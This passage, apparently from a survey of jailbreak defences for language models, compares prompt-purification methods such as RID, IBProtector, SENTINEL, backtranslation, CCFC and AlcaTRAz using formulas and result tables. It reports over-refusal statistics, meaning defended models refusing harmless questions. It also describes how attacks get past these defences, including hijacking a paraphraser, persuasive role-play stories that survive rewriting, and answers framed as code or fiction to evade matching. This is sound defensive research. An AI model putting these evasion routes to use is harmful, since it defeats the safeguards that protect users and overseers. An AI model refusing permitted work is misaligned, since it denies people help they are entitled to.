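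Long jailbreaks can confuse the extraction, so RID first deletes some of the user's tokens. (Li and colleagues call deletion the second phase, but the algorithm runs it before the extracted question exists.) It computes a loss from the probability that the model will begin with the label it is supposed to put before the extracted question. It then finds the gradient of the loss for each token in the user's text, deletes a few tokens, recomputes the gradients and repeats. With n tokens, a deletion fraction p and a fixed number of rounds s, each round removes

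k = ⌊n · p / s⌋

tokens, where the brackets mean rounding down. A 69-token jailbreak with p = 0.15 and three rounds loses three tokens a round, leaving 60.

The algorithm stops after the fixed number of rounds, without checking whether the loss has improved, the attack has gone or the request still makes sense. The paper recommends a p between 0.01 and 0.15 and between five and ten rounds. Even with a p of 0.15 and five rounds, the strongest of these settings for a short prompt, k is zero for any prompt of fewer than 34 tokens. The deletion stage would therefore leave the drug question unchanged, and only the extraction stage could change it.

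The published formula for choosing which tokens to delete doesn't seem to match Li and colleagues' explanation or their stated aim of lowering the loss. They reason that a token with a small gradient has little effect on the meaning and is safe to delete, but their algorithm selects the tokens with the most negative gradients, not those closest to zero. A strongly negative gradient means that the token makes the extraction label more likely, so deleting it should, to a first approximation, raise the loss. The same sign makes sense in GCG, which uses it to choose tokens to insert.

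Much of the defence's success doesn't depend on deletion anyway. On Vicuna-7B, the attack success rates were:

| Attack | No defence | Paraphrase | RID, extraction only | Full RID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG (optimised suffixes) | 100% | 20% | 8% | 4% |
| AutoDAN (evolved wording) | 88% | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| PAIR (reworded requests) | 88% | 26% | 2% | 2% |
| DeepInception (nested fictional scenes) | 100% | 100% | 2% | 0% |
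| SAP30 (jailbreak prompts) | 83% | 58% | 5% | 5% |

An attack counted as successful if the response contained no refusal phrase. GPT-4 also rated how harmful the answers were from 1 to 5, and with full RID the average rating was between 1.00 and 1.12 on all five attacks. Deletion made the clearest difference on SAP30, where it lowered the average rating from 1.38 to 1.12 without changing the success rate. On Llama-2-7B, success rates ranged from 0% to 32% without RID and were all zero with it.

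The comparison with paraphrasing suggests that extracting the question removes a fictional scene that rewording leaves intact. However, RID also includes a safety instruction, which was still present in the experiment with extraction alone. Goal Prioritization, a baseline that relies on instructions to put safety first, held the five success rates to between 2% and 12%, so some of RID's advantage could come from its instruction. Goal Prioritization's helpfulness score fell to 1.9 out of 5, though, compared with 4.0 for RID. Testing RID without the instruction would show how much the extraction contributes.

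On 800 ordinary instructions from the Just-Eval benchmark, GPT-style scores for qualities such as helpfulness and clarity fell only slightly. Vicuna's average went from 4.34 to 4.22 out of 5, and Llama 2's from 4.45 to 4.23. Factual accuracy improved a little on both. The answers became less engaging, most noticeably on Llama 2, whose engagement score fell from 4.79 to 4.27. Li and colleagues attribute the drop in engagement to the focus on the key question.

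They also checked whether the extracted question had the same intent as the original, but only on jailbreaks. The intent matched in 90% of cases on Vicuna but in 51% on Llama 2, mainly because Llama 2 often refused during the extraction. Refusing a jailbreak at this step is a good result, but a nurse asking about lethal doses would face another chance of an unnecessary refusal. The extraction could also discard text that a legitimate task depends on. If someone pastes in an angry complaint and asks for help with the grammar, most of the complaint is opinion, which the model has been told to leave out.

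In a test of ten prompts averaging roughly 600 tokens, RID increased the average response time from 4.5 to 6.9 seconds on Vicuna and from 10.3 to 16.4 seconds on Llama 2. Paraphrasing took longer, at 8.0 seconds on Vicuna and 20.2 seconds on Llama 2.

### Learning which tokens to keep

RID relies on the target model to recognise the request. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Protecting Your LLMs with Information Bottleneck*, instead train a small separate model, the extractor, to choose which tokens the target receives. Their system, IBProtector, starts from the information-bottleneck principle: keep as little of the input as possible, provided that it still indicates the right output. If X is the prompt, X_sub the part that remains and Y the expected answer, the best X_sub minimises

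α · I(X; X_sub) − I(Y; X_sub)

The mutual information I(A; B) measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. The first term penalises keeping much of the original prompt, and the second rewards keeping whatever helps predict the expected answer, which is a refusal for a jailbreak and a normal answer for an ordinary question. How common a token is matters only through its effect on these terms.

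Nobody can compute these quantities directly for long texts, and the compactness term can favour common words that carry little meaning. Liu and colleagues replace the formula with three losses that a program can calculate:

L = L_info + α · (L_M + λ · L_con)

The extractor is TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters, plus a small output layer. For each token t, it outputs a probability πₜ of keeping that token. During training, the token is randomly kept with probability πₜ and otherwise removed. A gradient can't pass through this random choice, so the backward pass uses a smooth approximation.

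L_info is low when the target model assigns a high probability to the expected answer after reading the edited prompt. It also penalises differences between the model's predictions for the edited and original prompts over the course of that answer.

L_M limits how much the extractor keeps:

L_M = Σ [ πₜ log(πₜ / r) + (1 − πₜ) log((1 − πₜ) / (1 − r)) ]

Here r is the target share of tokens to keep, 0.5 by default. At that default, a token with πₜ = 0.5 adds no penalty, while πₜ = 0.9 and πₜ = 0.1 each add about 0.37. The term therefore discourages confident decisions to keep or remove a token, but doesn't favour removal. With a smaller r, the extractor removes more tokens, which stops more attacks but also causes more refusals of ordinary questions.

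L_con is the average difference between neighbouring values of πₜ. It discourages isolated cuts, much like the switching penalty in the token-level detector from 2023. Changing its weight λ had little effect in the experiments.

IBProtector replaces each removed token with a full stop, because training needs something at every position for gradients to flow through. Using random tokens instead lowered the success rate of PAIR on Llama 2 from 16.7% to 1.7%, but it also lowered the share of ordinary questions the model answered from 97% to 67%. A garbled prompt may cause refusals whether or not the request is harmful.

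The training data consisted of 400 PAIR jailbreaks, 400 GCG jailbreaks and 400 trivia questions with their expected responses. The main test used 120 other jailbreaks of each kind. The last attack row below combines AutoDAN, GPTFuzz and ReNeLLM, three attacks that the extractor had not seen in training:

| | Vicuna-13B, no defence | Vicuna-13B, IBProtector | Llama-2-7B, no defence | Llama-2-7B, IBProtector |
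|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 87.5% | 19.2% | 67.5% | 16.7% |
| GCG | 82.5% | 1.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% |
| Unseen attacks | 88.6% | 18.9% | 29.0% | 0.7% |
| Trivia questions answered | 97.8% | 96.5% | 98.7% | 97.0% |

The success on unseen attacks suggests that the extractor learned more than the surface features of its training examples. Some of the remaining 19% for PAIR on Vicuna may come from fluent jailbreaks that disguise the request so well that removing other words exposes no plainly harmful sentence.

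Liu and colleagues also tested ciphers on GPT-4. IBProtector lowered the attack success rate from 56% to 24% for a Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter along the alphabet, and from 30% to 18% for Morse code. But they applied the defence before encoding the request. A deployed defence would receive the request already encoded, so these results don't show whether IBProtector could purify an encoded request.

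When PAIR could keep rewriting its prompts against the defended system, it succeeded on 52% of requests on Vicuna and 36% on Llama 2, down from 92% and 52% without a defence, and it needed more attempts. Ready-made PAIR prompts succeeded much less often against the defended system.

IBProtector increased the average response time only slightly, from 4.59 to 4.89 seconds, and took about 15 to 25 minutes to train. However, the training method requires an extractor that divides text into the same tokens as the target model, as well as gradients from the target. For closed models, Liu and colleagues propose reinforcement learning. The extractor would edit a prompt, the target would answer, and the extractor would receive a reward when the answer resembled the expected one. Other terms in the training objective would keep the edited prompt compact and stop the extractor from changing too much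 during training.

They did not test this version, partly because it would need a lot of training data and the attacks rarely worked on closed models. But they did use the extractor trained with Vicuna-13B on other models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, and it reduced the success of PAIR there too. So a defender may not need gradients from the model they want to protect.

The utility figures are less convincing. Trivia questions appeared in both the training and the test data, and the measure counts any answer, even a wrong one. In one of the paper's examples, the extractor removed one ingredient and parts of two others from a long question about an American cornmeal dish, and the model still gave the correct answer, hush puppies. Removing a number from an arithmetic problem would do more harm than removing an ingredient did here. In another example, PAIR had produced a harmless question about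 how to reach a larger audience online. Llama 2 gave normal advice in response to the original question but called the edited version unclear and potentially harmful.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reactivating Alignment*, tested IBProtector on a wider mix of 2,000 ordinary prompts. With the defence, Llama-2-7B refused 33.5% of them and Vicuna-7B refused 33.1%. Without it, both refused less than 1%. On questions that sound harmful but are safe, the refusal rate was 88% on Llama 2 and 69% on Vicuna. The researchers had developed a competing defence, and they used GPT-4 rather than a list of phrases to identify refusals, but neither fact seems likely to explain such a large gap from the original result. IBProtector's extractor was trained on short trivia questions and may work badly on other kinds of request.

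### Leaving the user's prompt intact

A defence can extract the user's request and still pass the original prompt to the model unchanged. *SecurityLingua* (Li, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) extracts the request with prompt compression, a technique originally meant to save computation by dropping unimportant words. A small classifier estimates the probability that each word belongs to the user's real intention and keeps the words that score above 0.5. The system then puts the compressed request in the target model's system prompt as a statement of what the user wants, and the user's original prompt follows.

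To train the classifier, the team collected about 221,000 pairs of full and compressed prompts, nearly half of them malicious. Language models wrote most of the compressed versions or expanded short requests into longer ones. GPT-4o refused to process 73.7% of the malicious prompts, so the team gave those to less restrictive models. Such refusals are a practical obstacle for any defence that relies on a safety-trained model to extract harmful requests, and RID had the same problem with Llama 2.

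Li, Ahn and colleagues report that SecurityLingua defends effectively, preserves utility and adds negligible delay. They say that SmoothLLM and erase-and-check, which checks shortened versions of a prompt, use 10 to 100 times the normal number of tokens, whereas SecurityLingua adds only a short summary. Since the model still receives the full question, a bad summary can't remove a detail such as the name of a drug. It could still mislead the model, for instance by mentioning the crime in a novelist's request but not the novel. The attack text also stays in the prompt, so the defence works only if the summary influences the model enough to counteract it.

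*Reactivating Alignment* introduces SENTINEL, a defence that also leaves the prompt intact but uses the extracted text only to decide whether to stop the answer. SENTINEL lets the target model begin answering, assuming that an answer to a jailbreak will reveal what the attacker wanted. If a prompt disguises a request for dangerous instructions as a poem, the answer will still be about those instructions. SENTINEL compares short stretches of the prompt and the answer, and gives high importance scores to tokens in stretches with similar meanings.

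More precisely, it gives each stretch of the prompt a weight in p and each stretch of the answer a weight in q, with each set of weights adding up to 1. It then minimises

pᵀD_xy q − α · (pᵀD_xx p + qᵀD_yy q)

where the D terms contain the distances between the stretches' meanings. The first part favours stretches of the prompt that match stretches of the answer. The part in brackets rewards variety, so that the weight doesn't all fall on one phrase. A token's importance is the average score of the stretches that contain it.

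The next choice is how much to remove. A low threshold keeps most of the attack text, while a high one may remove too much of the request, and the best level differs from prompt to prompt. Choosing λ in the toy purifier posed the same problem. SENTINEL instead applies several thresholds, evenly spaced between 0 and 1, and keeps the few resulting versions that differ most from one another.

It then scores each version by how strongly the model's hidden state points in the refusal direction, and averages the scores. If the average is more than two standard deviations above the mean for benign text, the system stops the answer and adds a refusal. The target model never answers an edited prompt, so a bad edit can cause a false alarm or a missed attack but can't change the question the model answers. The checks run periodically while the model writes its answer, so they add computation throughout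 the response.

On Vicuna-7B, *Reactivating Alignment* reports the following attack success rates, with 300 test cases for each attack, and refusal rates:

| | No defence | IBProtector | SENTINEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 82% | 17% | 6% |
| PAIR | 67% | 32% | 7% |
| GPTFuzz (mutated templates) | 40% | 19% | 4% |
| Few-shot examples | 35% | 5% | 4% |
| AutoDAN | 85% | 7% | 3% |
| RADICAL (mixed with benign tasks) | 58% | 1% | 1% |
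| DSA (split into fragments) | 14% | 7% | 5% |
| Ordinary prompts refused | 0.5% | 33% | 2% |
| Safe but harmful-sounding prompts refused | 5% | 69% | 21% |

SENTINEL does better than IBProtector in nearly every comparison, especially against PAIR. But it still refuses about one in five safe questions that sound harmful, four times as many as the undefended model. On Llama 2, it raised the refusal rate for these questions from 16% to 34%. It also slightly reduced general abilities, with Llama-3-8B's score on a set of school mathematics problems falling from 68.7% to 66.4%. The four target models are from 2023 and 2024, so the results provide little evidence of how much a current model would gain.

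When Chen and colleagues replaced the importance scores with random ones, the model refused the extracted text much less often. This is good evidence that finding the request matters, and that the benefit doesn't come only from removing words. They also tested attacks designed with full access to the model and the defence, and none succeeded in more than 7% of cases. Attacks that hid the request from the matching step tended to produce off-topic answers or gibberish, while attacks that stayed on topic exposed the request again. But this trade-off depends on the answer resembling the request, so an attacker might avoid it by getting the model to write the answer in code or as a story about something else.

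## Backtranslation and other rewriting by a language model

RID and SecurityLingua extract the request from a prompt. A language model can also rewrite the whole prompt in its own words, and the target model then answers the new version. The rewriter draws each word from its own distribution of likely text, so the result tends to read like something a person might type, even though no step computes a likelihood or searches for a better prompt.

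As with DiffTextPure's restorer, Bayes' rule connects this to the objective of likelihood minus distance. If x is the original prompt and x′ the rewritten one, the rewriter samples x′ with a log-probability that is, apart from a constant,

log p(x′) + log p(x | x′)

The second term is high when x is a plausible way of expressing x′, so it serves as the distance penalty. The balance between the two terms depends on the instruction and the rewriter's training, since there is no λ to adjust. For example, a model told to copy the prompt exactly would reproduce gibberish as readily as English.

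A rewriter can drop a suffix, whereas DiffTextPure has to keep the number of tokens fixed. The rewriter also has the word "nitisinone" from the drug question in its input, so it can copy the word instead of predicting what belongs in a gap.

### Paraphrasing as a baseline

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, had GPT-3.5 paraphrase each prompt before the target model read it. The attack was a 20-token GCG suffix, optimised on Vicuna and Guanaco together. The attack success rates were:

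| Target model | Request with suffix | Same prompt, paraphrased | Plain request, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Guanaco-7B | 96% | 33% | 31% |
| Alpaca-7B | 96% | 88% | 95% |

On Vicuna and Guanaco, paraphrasing removed almost all of the suffix's effect. The remaining successes reflect how often each model answers harmful requests without an attack. Alpaca answers nearly all such requests, so it was unlikely to refuse a clean version of one.

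Paraphrasing also made answers to ordinary requests worse. Performance on the AlpacaEval instructions fell by about 10% for Vicuna and Alpaca and 15% for Guanaco. Jain and colleagues capped each paraphrase at 100 tokens, so performance on long requests would probably fall even more. They suggest paraphrasing only the prompts that a detector has flagged. After a false alarm, the user would then get a somewhat worse answer rather than no answer.

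### Guessing the request from the answer

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation*, reconstruct a prompt from the model's answer. The target model first answers the user's prompt, and the system withholds the answer. If the answer is a refusal, the user gets a stock refusal. Otherwise, a second language model reads the answer without seeing the prompt and guesses a request that could have produced it. The target model then responds to the guessed request. If it refuses, the system refuses the original prompt too. If it answers, the user receives the first answer.

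In one example, PAIR presented a request to plan a theft through the persona of a criminal mastermind. A paraphrase kept the persona and the instruction to begin the reply agreeably, and GPT-3.5 complied. Backtranslation produced a short, one-sentence request about stealing from a valuable target, and GPT-3.5 refused it.

The attacker can influence the guessed prompt only through the target model's answer, which normally contains no trace of a gibberish suffix or of most of a role-play story. To get past the check, the attacker needs an answer that is useful but still suggests an innocent request. This is harder than disguising a prompt, but it is possible because a prompt can also dictate the form of the answer.

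The guess is sometimes wrong, and the guesser's instructions make this worse for honest users by asking for the most harmful request whenever several would fit. Wang and colleagues therefore test whether the guess could plausibly have led to the answer. For a guess s′ and an answer with tokens a₁, a₂ and so on, they compute

ℓ = (1/N) · Σ log P(aᵢ | s′, a₁, …, aᵢ₋₁)

over the first N = 150 tokens, using the target model's probabilities. If ℓ is no higher than a threshold γ, the system discards the guess and returns the first answer. They set γ to −2, which corresponds to a perplexity of e², or about 7.4.

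The threshold had a modest effect. With no filter, Vicuna-13B's average score on MT-Bench fell from 6.80 to 6.11 out of 10. With γ at −2, the score was 6.34 and PAIR's success rate stayed at 6%. Raising γ to −1 improved the score only to 6.40 and increased PAIR's success rate to 10%.

One reason may be that ℓ is a weak test of the guess. The model predicts each token using all the earlier ones, and the first sentences of an answer reveal its topic whatever the prompt was. A wrong guess may therefore lower ℓ only slightly. The filter also reduces safety, because the defence releases the harmful answer when its guess about a jailbreak is poor.

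### How well backtranslation worked

The main tests used 50 AdvBench requests. In the attack success rates below, "adaptive" means that PAIR could keep rewriting its prompts against the defended system:

| Attack and target model | No defence | Paraphrasing | SmoothLLM | Backtranslation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, Vicuna-13B | 92% | 16% | 8% | 2% |
| AutoDAN, Vicuna-13B | 96% | 70% | 76% | 4% |
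| PAIR, Vicuna-13B | 92% | 20% | 24% | 6% |
| PAIR, adaptive, Vicuna-13B | 92% | 96% | 98% | 44% |
| PAIR, GPT-3.5 | 64% | 22% | 30% | 12% |
| PAIR, adaptive, GPT-3.5 | 64% | 36% | 72% | 24% |
| PAP (persuasion), GPT-3.5 | 92% | 62% | 80% | 30% |

Backtranslation's advantage is largest on readable attacks such as AutoDAN, where paraphrasing mostly restates the jailbreak. It also stopped more than 90% of attempts with every fixed jailbreak template tested. On one template, paraphrasing and SmoothLLM did worse than no defence.

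The absolute rates probably overstate how well every defence in the table works. GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 to 10 for harm, and only a 10 counted as a successful attack, so an answer rated 9 counted as a success for the defence. For PAP, however, any rating above the lowest counted as a successful attack. The target models are from 2023, so the comparison between defences is more useful than the absolute rates.

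Adding one example of a refusal to the prompt is a much simpler defence, and it sometimes did better than backtranslation. On GPT-3.5, it limited PAP to a 10% success rate, compared with 30% for backtranslation, and ready-made PAIR prompts to 2%, compared with 12%. But it was less consistent than backtranslation and far weaker on Vicuna, where AutoDAN still succeeded 78% of the time.

On MT-Bench, backtranslation lowered GPT-3.5's score from 8.71 to 8.60 and Llama 2's from 7.36 to 7.26. Vicuna lost more, as the threshold experiment showed, and scored higher with paraphrasing, at 6.69. Backtranslation never edits an answer that it lets through, so nearly all of the loss must come from unnecessary refusals. If a refusal gets the minimum score of 1, Vicuna's loss corresponds to refusing about 8% of ordinary prompts.

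Some of those refusals may be false positives, because the system recognises a refusal by searching the response for fixed phrases. These include "illegal", "unethical" and "Hello!", so the user would get a refusal instead of a good answer about which fireworks are illegal. But accidental matches late in the second response explain little of the protection, because GCG's success rate rose only from 2% to 4% when the team generated just the first 20 tokens of that response.

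Full backtranslation increased the average time for an MT-Bench prompt from 42 to 87 seconds, but the version that stops early took only 50. The choice of guesser made little difference, so a small model may be enough.

Wang and colleagues point out that the method needs a target model that refuses plain harmful requests, an assumption that failed for Alpaca. The method can also fail when the guess misses the harmful intent, and they expect it to struggle with ciphers, which the guessing model may be unable to read. They did not run GCG or AutoDAN against the defended system, because those attacks need output probabilities, which are hard to define for a process with several stages.

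### Purifiers for altered classifier inputs

Other researchers have used language models to repair text that an attacker altered to fool a classifier. In *Adversarial Text Purification*, Moraffah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 to rewrite film reviews and news items after TextFooler swapped some of their words. When TextFooler could choose from 50 substitutes for each word, the rewriting raised BERT's accuracy on AG News to 81.3%, compared with 34.9% for the masking method of Li, Song and Qiu.

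However, Moraffah and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the correct label, which a real defender wouldn't know, and asked for a sentence that the classifier would assign to that label. When they asked only for a paraphrase, accuracy was 52.7%. This figure is more realistic, and is still higher than the accuracy with masking.

*Large Language Model Sentinel* (Lin, Tanaka and Zhao, 2024) introduced LLAMOS, which rewrites the input without receiving the label. It instructs a language model to change as few characters as possible, correct spelling, remove redundant symbols and leave natural sentences alone. On a set of film-review sentences, LLAMOS cut the attack success rate from 56% to 24% with GPT-3.5 as the classifier, and from 67% to 21% with Llama 2.

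One attack added a sad face to the end of a positive review, which made the classifier label it negative, and LLAMOS sometimes left the face in place. An extra instruction describing the added symbols raised accuracy against this kind of attack from 89% to 98%, but someone has to notice the attack before they can write that instruction. Another attack inserted "not" into "it's a charming and often affecting journey" and added a random username. LLAMOS removed the username but kept "not". This counted as an error, though it's hard to see what else a purifier could do, since the altered sentence is a natural negative review.

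Lin and colleagues also alternated between an attacking model and the purifier on the same sentences. Accuracy was 96% after the first purification and 56% after the next attack. It kept rising and falling, and was 91% after the fifth purification and 28% after the next attack.

### Checking the request twice

*CCFC* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also uses a rewritten prompt as a check. The method gives a language model a few examples of disguised requests with their plain versions, then asks it to reduce the user's prompt to a one-line core question. The target model answers two prompts. One contains only the core question, and the other contains the core question, the full original prompt and the core question again, hence the name Core & Core-Full-Core.

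The system refuses if either response is a refusal, or if a safety classifier then judges either one harmful. Otherwise the user gets the answer to the longer prompt. Because that prompt includes the original text, a detail missing from the core question can still reach the model. The longer prompt may also disrupt an optimised suffix, because the suffix no longer comes right before the answer.

On Vicuna-7B, CCFC reduced GCG's success rate from 100% to 6%, AutoDAN's from 88% to 0%, PAIR's from 88% to 2% and DeepInception's from 100% to 2%. On Llama 2, which was harder to jailbreak, no attack succeeded more than 2% of the time with CCFC. The strongest baseline, which has a language model judge the prompt several times and combines the verdicts, did nearly as well on Vicuna, with success rates of 12%, 2%, 2% and 8% for the same four attacks. As in the DiffTextPure tests, an attack counted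 as successful if the response contained no refusal phrase, so some of the responses counted as successes may have been harmless.

One of the paper's examples suggests that the safety classifier matters a great deal. The attack presented a request for instructions on hacking government databases as part of a video game. The extracted core question kept the video game framing, so the model responded with harmless advice on writing a game tutorial. The model answered the longer prompt with real hacking steps, which only the classifier stopped. Testing CCFC without the classifier would show how much the extraction contributes. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that extraction may be less effective when the harmful intent is part of a coherent story.

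On 500 ordinary instructions, average answer quality was almost unchanged, at 4.35 out of 5 against 4.34 on Vicuna and 4.40 against 4.43 on Llama 2. These results are reassuring, but harmless questions that sound alarming would be a harder test, because the model is told to extract the "core harmful question" from every prompt and all the examples it is shown are harmful. The extraction could easily make a security trainee's question sound worse than it was. CCFC also generates two complete answers for every prompt it accepts, so it needs at least twice the usual computation, though the two can run in parallel.

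*DoubtProbe* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the information lost in rewriting to detect jailbreaks. One model call turns the prompt into a structured list of its contents, another rebuilds the prompt from that list alone, and a third compares the result with the original. If two different prompts produce the same list, no model can recover both from it, so anything the list omits stays lost. A jailbreak that scatters its request across code or symbols tends to come back incomplete, and the system blocks it. A separate check looks for harmful intent in the original prompt and can also block it.

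With Qwen2.5-72B, DoubtProbe reduced the success rate of code-based attacks from 15.2% to 0.1%, and of random suffix searches from 83% to 0%. It was much less effective against role-play prompts like "Do Anything Now", whose success rate fell from 43% to 25%, because a coherent story survives being taken apart and rebuilt. The system refused about 2% of ordinary prompts and 1.6% of harmless prompts that look suspicious. It added only 5% to the response time in a small test, because the checks run while the target model writes its answer.

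### When the rewriter refuses, obeys or copies

The rewriter is itself a language model that reads the attacker's text, so it may refuse the task. In experiments by Jain and colleagues, GPT-3.5 sometimes declined to paraphrase harmful requests, which is why the attack success rate against Alpaca fell slightly below the rate for plain requests. They see this as a possible second benefit, because an attacker must then get past the safety training of two models. The extra step can also block legitimate questions, as with RID and the GPT-4o restorer in DiffTextPure.

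A rewriter may also follow the prompt instead of rewriting it. On rare occasions, GPT-3.5 answered a harmless instruction and returned its answer as the paraphrase, and Vicuna thanked the user for the information. An attacker can exploit this deliberately. Jain and colleagues, with full access to the weights of a Llama 2 paraphraser, found an input that made it output all ten tokens of a chosen gibberish string. A rewriter manipulated this way would pass the attack on to the target model. The researchers expect such an attack to be much harder when the attacker can't see the paraphraser's parameters. Backtranslation is less exposed because the model that guesses the prompt reads only the target model's response.

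The most common problem is probably that a faithful paraphrase of a persuasive story is still persuasive. When Wang and colleagues paraphrased a long AutoDAN prompt, the new version kept the invented persona and every instruction to ignore the rules, and Vicuna complied again. The problem seems to persist with newer models. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, fluent attacks had an average success rate of 16.0% against a defence that rewrites each prompt in seven ways and takes a vote, compared with 13.3% with no defence.

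### AlcaTRAz: a fixed rule instead of a rewriter

The AlcaTRAz defence inserts punctuation by applying the same learned rule to every prompt. It needs no extra model call, and it can't refuse or obey the prompt, as a language model asked to rewrite it might. It makes the text less likely, so it is not strictly a purifier, but it is a useful comparison for the rewriters.

The rule picks relative positions in the prompt, such as 30% of the way through, and adds punctuation before, after or around the token there. The drug question might become "Can I [drink] grapefruit juice while I take! nitisinone?", with every word intact. The insertions are at least four tokens apart, and together they can be at most 60% as long as the prompt.

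To find the rule, Reš and colleagues evolved a population of 50 candidates over 105 generations. They scored each one on 230 prompts, made by applying 22 attacks to ten cybersecurity requests and including the plain versions. The search minimised

Σ J(response, request) + 0.01 · Σ (relative increase in prompt length)

where J is a judge's harm score from 0 to 10. The objective doesn't mention legitimate questions, so only the limits on inserted text protect them.

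The final test covered 33 open models and other prompts. Lower scores are better for harmful requests and higher scores are better for benign questions.

| Defence | Average score, harmful requests | Harmful requests scoring 8–10 | Average score, benign questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.65 | 49.8% | 8.62 |
| Llama Guard (safety classifier) | 1.30 | 6.0% | 1.10 |
| RA-LLM (random deletion) | 5.52 | 52.7% | 8.28 |
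| Goal Prioritization | 5.98 | 54.8% | 5.70 |
| AlcaTRAz | 4.48 | 26.9% | 8.35 |

AlcaTRAz offers the best compromise between safety and benign score. Adding its gain in safety to its change in benign score gives 2.17 − 0.27 = 1.90, compared with 0.79 for RA-LLM and negative totals for the other two. Llama Guard's benign score is low enough to suggest that the set-up may be partly responsible, and Reš and colleagues caution against generalising from it. Even with AlcaTRAz, more than a quarter of harmful requests received a score of 8 or higher, so they recommend it only as one layer of defence among several.

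The protection varied widely between attacks. The median score fell from 9 to 2 for one cipher attack and from 9 to 3 for an attack built on invented citations, but it was still 8 for suffixes found by random search. In rare cases, the punctuation turned a refusal into an answer.

It isn't clear how much the learning contributes. Reš and colleagues did not compare the rule with random punctuation of the same length, a comparison they call the decisive missing experiment. The same judge model guided the search and scored the final test, so the rule's measured success may partly depend on that judge's quirks. The benign questions were all short questions from Quora. Code would be a much harder test, because a single stray bracket can change what a program does.

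## What purification costs ordinary users

Nearly everyone who writes to a public chatbot has a legitimate request, so most of the prompts a purifier edits are not attacks. The edits can change a request's meaning, for example by turning a question about one drug into a question about another. They can drop a detail, such as a word limit or a web address, or lead the target model to refuse a question it would otherwise have answered. Purification also adds delay and expense, even for prompts it leaves unchanged.

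### What the usual tests measure and miss

Dang and colleagues use a typical mix of utility tests. They compare answers on AlpacaEval and check accuracy on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems. They also measure how often a defence causes unnecessary refusals, using 250 prompts from XSTest and 300 from OKTest that are harmless but resemble unsafe ones.

Comparing answers can reveal that a purifier has changed a prompt's meaning, but the average win rate can hide rare, severe failures. Suppose the undefended model wins 80% of its comparisons and a purifier ruins 2% of its answers. The win rate falls by about 1.6 points. With AlpacaEval's 805 instructions, the margin of error is nearly 3 points, so the drop might go unnoticed.

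The effect of paraphrasing also depends on the task. When Google tested it on Gemini 1.5 Flash, the average quality of email summaries rose from 0.287 to 0.305, but a summary leaves out most details anyway. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* acknowledges that paraphrasing could do much more harm to complicated or detailed prompts, which the test data may not have included.

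More demanding tasks do show a loss. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, measured 11 defences on open models from 2024, including one in which the model paraphrases each prompt before answering it. They also used IFEval, whose instructions a program can check. These are some of their results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Test | No defence | Self-paraphrase | SmoothLLM | Perplexity filter |
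|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 81% | 64% | 55% | 81% |
| Following exact instructions (IFEval) | 75% | 18% | 65% | 74% |
| Multiple-choice law questions | 31% | 26% | 31% | 31% |

Paraphrasing did the most damage to exact instructions, probably because a paraphrase can preserve the topic and still drop a rule about format or length. SmoothLLM's random character changes hurt mathematics badly but had no effect on the law questions. A legal question with a few typos is usually still understandable, but one wrong digit ruins a sum. *You Can't Eat Your Cake and Have It Too* (Mai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reported that SmoothLLM never lowered accuracy by more than one point on seven older models, but it measured accuracy only with multiple-choice questions, which are little guide to how the defence would affect a calculation.

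Accuracy can also change for reasons unrelated to knowledge. In the same study, one version of Mistral-7B rose from 18% to 50% after safety fine-tuning, mainly because it began answering in the required format.

Accuracy tests are also a poor measure of unnecessary refusals, because hardly any of their questions sound dangerous. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) tested two defences that add safety text to the prompt, Self-Reminder and RPO. With either defence, the average refusal rate on ordinary science, mathematics and programming questions was below 1%. On XSTest, which includes harmless questions that sound dangerous, the refusal rate rose from 12% without a defence to 20% with Self-Reminder and 28% with RPO.

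XSTest includes questions such as how best to steal a car in the video game GTA 4. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* (2026) reports refusals on XSTest only for defences that detect attacks, on the grounds that other defences do not refuse requests directly. But an edited prompt can make the target model refuse. Mai and colleagues tested SmoothLLM on 500 alarming-sounding prompts, such as a question about killing a mosquito, and found that it raised the false refusal rate from 11% to 29% on Vicuna and from 19% to 36% on Llama 3. Half of the prompts were labelled "controversial", so some of those refusals may have been reasonable.

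A low refusal rate can also be misleading. If a purifier turns the question about stealing a car into one about buying a car, the model will answer, and this will count as a success on the test. With self-paraphrasing, Llama-3.1-8B fully refused only 2.8% of the safe XSTest prompts, down from 4.8%. But it also accepted 31.5% of the unsafe ones, up from 7.5%, so it had not become better at distinguishing safe prompts from unsafe ones.

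### Legitimate text that looks improbable

Some legitimate requests depend on the text that a purifier is most likely to change. A programmer may paste in code and ask why it fails. The bug is often the least likely part of the code, because working programs are more common than that particular mistake. A good purifier might correct the bug, and the target model would then correctly report that the code it received looks fine. Someone who asks for help with spelling could have the same problem.

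Web addresses are harder still, because many contain random identifiers. A random identifier of 11 characters, each chosen from 64 possibilities, has a log-probability of about −11 × ln 64, or −46, not far from the −55 of the gibberish suffix in the toy prompt. If a purifier hid the whole identifier, a restorer would have one chance in 7 × 10¹⁹ of guessing it. Mathematical notation is often more regular, but the numbers in a problem can be just as arbitrary.

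The sanitiser in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Exploits with Responsible AI Considerations* (2025) removes web addresses, encoded text and symbols that attackers often use to disguise requests. It then translates the prompt into another language, such as German, and back. This may well disrupt an attack, but if a user asks for help with a web address, the sanitiser would delete the address.

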